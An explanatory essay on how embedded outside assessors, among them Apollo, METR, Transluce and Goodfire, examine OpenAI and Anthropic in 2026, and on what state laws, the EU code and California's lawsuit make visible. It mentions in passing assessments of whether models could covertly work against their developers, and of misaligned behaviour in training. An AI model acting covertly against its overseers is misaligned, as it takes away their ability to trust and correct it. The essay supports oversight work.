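An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. Outside testing is older than this arrangement. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations before deployment since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested abilities such as deception, long-running autonomous work and cyberattacks. Unlike those groups, an embedded assessor can also study how the company trains and monitors the model.

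On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman publicly promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with its first four assessors. The terms below come mainly from thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
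|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One training run; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
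| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the same programme that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

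This is a serious obstacle to checking a review. An assessor most needs to meet the employee who thinks a manager suppressed an objection, but that employee may well not be on a list the company drew up. If the employee contacts the assessor anyway, the company finds out.

Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages could show when somebody first noticed a problem and who told them not to worry about it, but a formal report written afterwards may omit both.

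Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect its conclusions. Findings that rest only on interviews need OpenAI's attestation. OpenAI can also withhold material from the assessors for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

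### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to walk it back quietly. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not hired to do one specific job. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this needed negotiating after Altman's public commitment.

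Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would examine and had set different terms for each of them. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article compared the agreements with METR's October recommendation of access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

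OpenAI has responded that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

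A narrow assignment may teach METR more than a hurried review of the whole company would. Within the training run it has been given, METR can set its own priorities, look at intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones. Nathan Calvin of Encode found METR's new assignment extremely narrow but still called the four agreements reasonable collaborations.

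But Altman promised broader access than this. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference very well, because Anthropic had offered much broader access a month earlier.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have to work from a list of approved people.

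METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require cuts only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the cuts were justified, but may not reveal what was cut, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will be able to publish without permission, subject to cuts that they can publicly dispute.

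The six also work apart from the rest of METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it hard for the six to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The two also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they would spend most of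 their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the whole company, but six people could still follow one release from the first test to the final approval and learn a good deal about how the process works.

### Can any assessor examine the deliberations?

None of OpenAI's four agreements, as announced, lets an assessor attend SAG or SSC meetings, read their minutes or interview their members about a decision. thezvi objects more broadly that none of the agreements assigns an assessor to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

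Transluce may come closest to being able to check the review. It and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information could show what the SAG received and whether a worrying result changed its advice. But the assessment is only an intention so far, and the information could be anything from the SAG's papers to a presentation about its procedures.

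METR is in a better position at Anthropic, because its right to publish covers the company's practices, and the risk assessment teams' tools presumably include drafts of the documents sent to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic's announcement, as reported, does not mention the deliberations of the officer or the board. If lawyers take part in a discussion, the exclusion for privileged material might also cover some of the record.

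METR has also assessed several developers independently of any launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which unpublished details METR could make public. Such an assessment can show that a company's protections are weak, but not whether its reviewers noticed the weakness before a particular release.

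### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which governance practices they use to make sure these reviews happen. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties mostly cover the published policy, and a developer does not have to publish the reviewers' names, advice or votes.

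SB 53 covers the review indirectly, by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a review and the company skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A superficial review is much harder to punish. For example, OpenAI's rules don't set a minimum time for reading the evidence, so a committee that spent ten minutes on a Safeguards Report might have fully complied.

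SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, who may include people involved in the review. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports it receives.

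A member of the SAG's staff could therefore tell the state that a required review never took place, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. But these rules do not list journalists or outside assessors among the people she may tell, so telling METR would be riskier. A complaint that a review was lawful but careless might not be protected unless she could connect it to a specific danger.

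Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a regulator receives the company's own account of its review, though the public may see only a summary. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed, including any part that outside evaluators played. The company also agrees to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risks, and to give the people responsible adequate resources. The code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign it can try to show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act.

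New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows California's SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like SB 53, the act mainly covers the published policy and whether the company follows it. An active office could question a company more closely about how it approved a model, but the act doesn't make the reviewers' deliberations public.

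Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can cover the review itself, because an auditor who checks compliance has to look at records of what happened as well as the policy. But an audit that checks only procedure, like the yearly compliance review in Anthropic's policy, could pass a committee that never read the report. To find out whether the committee noticed a badly designed test, the auditor would need technical experts and permission to question the committee's judgement, which would make the audit slower and more expensive.

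### What a court could force OpenAI to disclose

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could reveal more than any of these routine disclosures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance. The state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. The attorney general's count of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office, so it does not mean anyone has confirmed 80 attacks.

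A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, had already demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company can refuse such a demand or answer only part of it. If the state sues, it can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents and make its employees testify.

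The case is about development and testing, not a particular launch. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". To prove this, the state would have good reason to ask what the SAG and the SSC knew about the testing environment, when they learned it, and what they told management to do. The attorney general already has some insight into the SSC that the public lacks, through his 2025 agreement with the company.

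According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour and has published technical and independent reports. It could still object that some records are privileged or too sensitive to release, and a settlement could keep the rest private. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.
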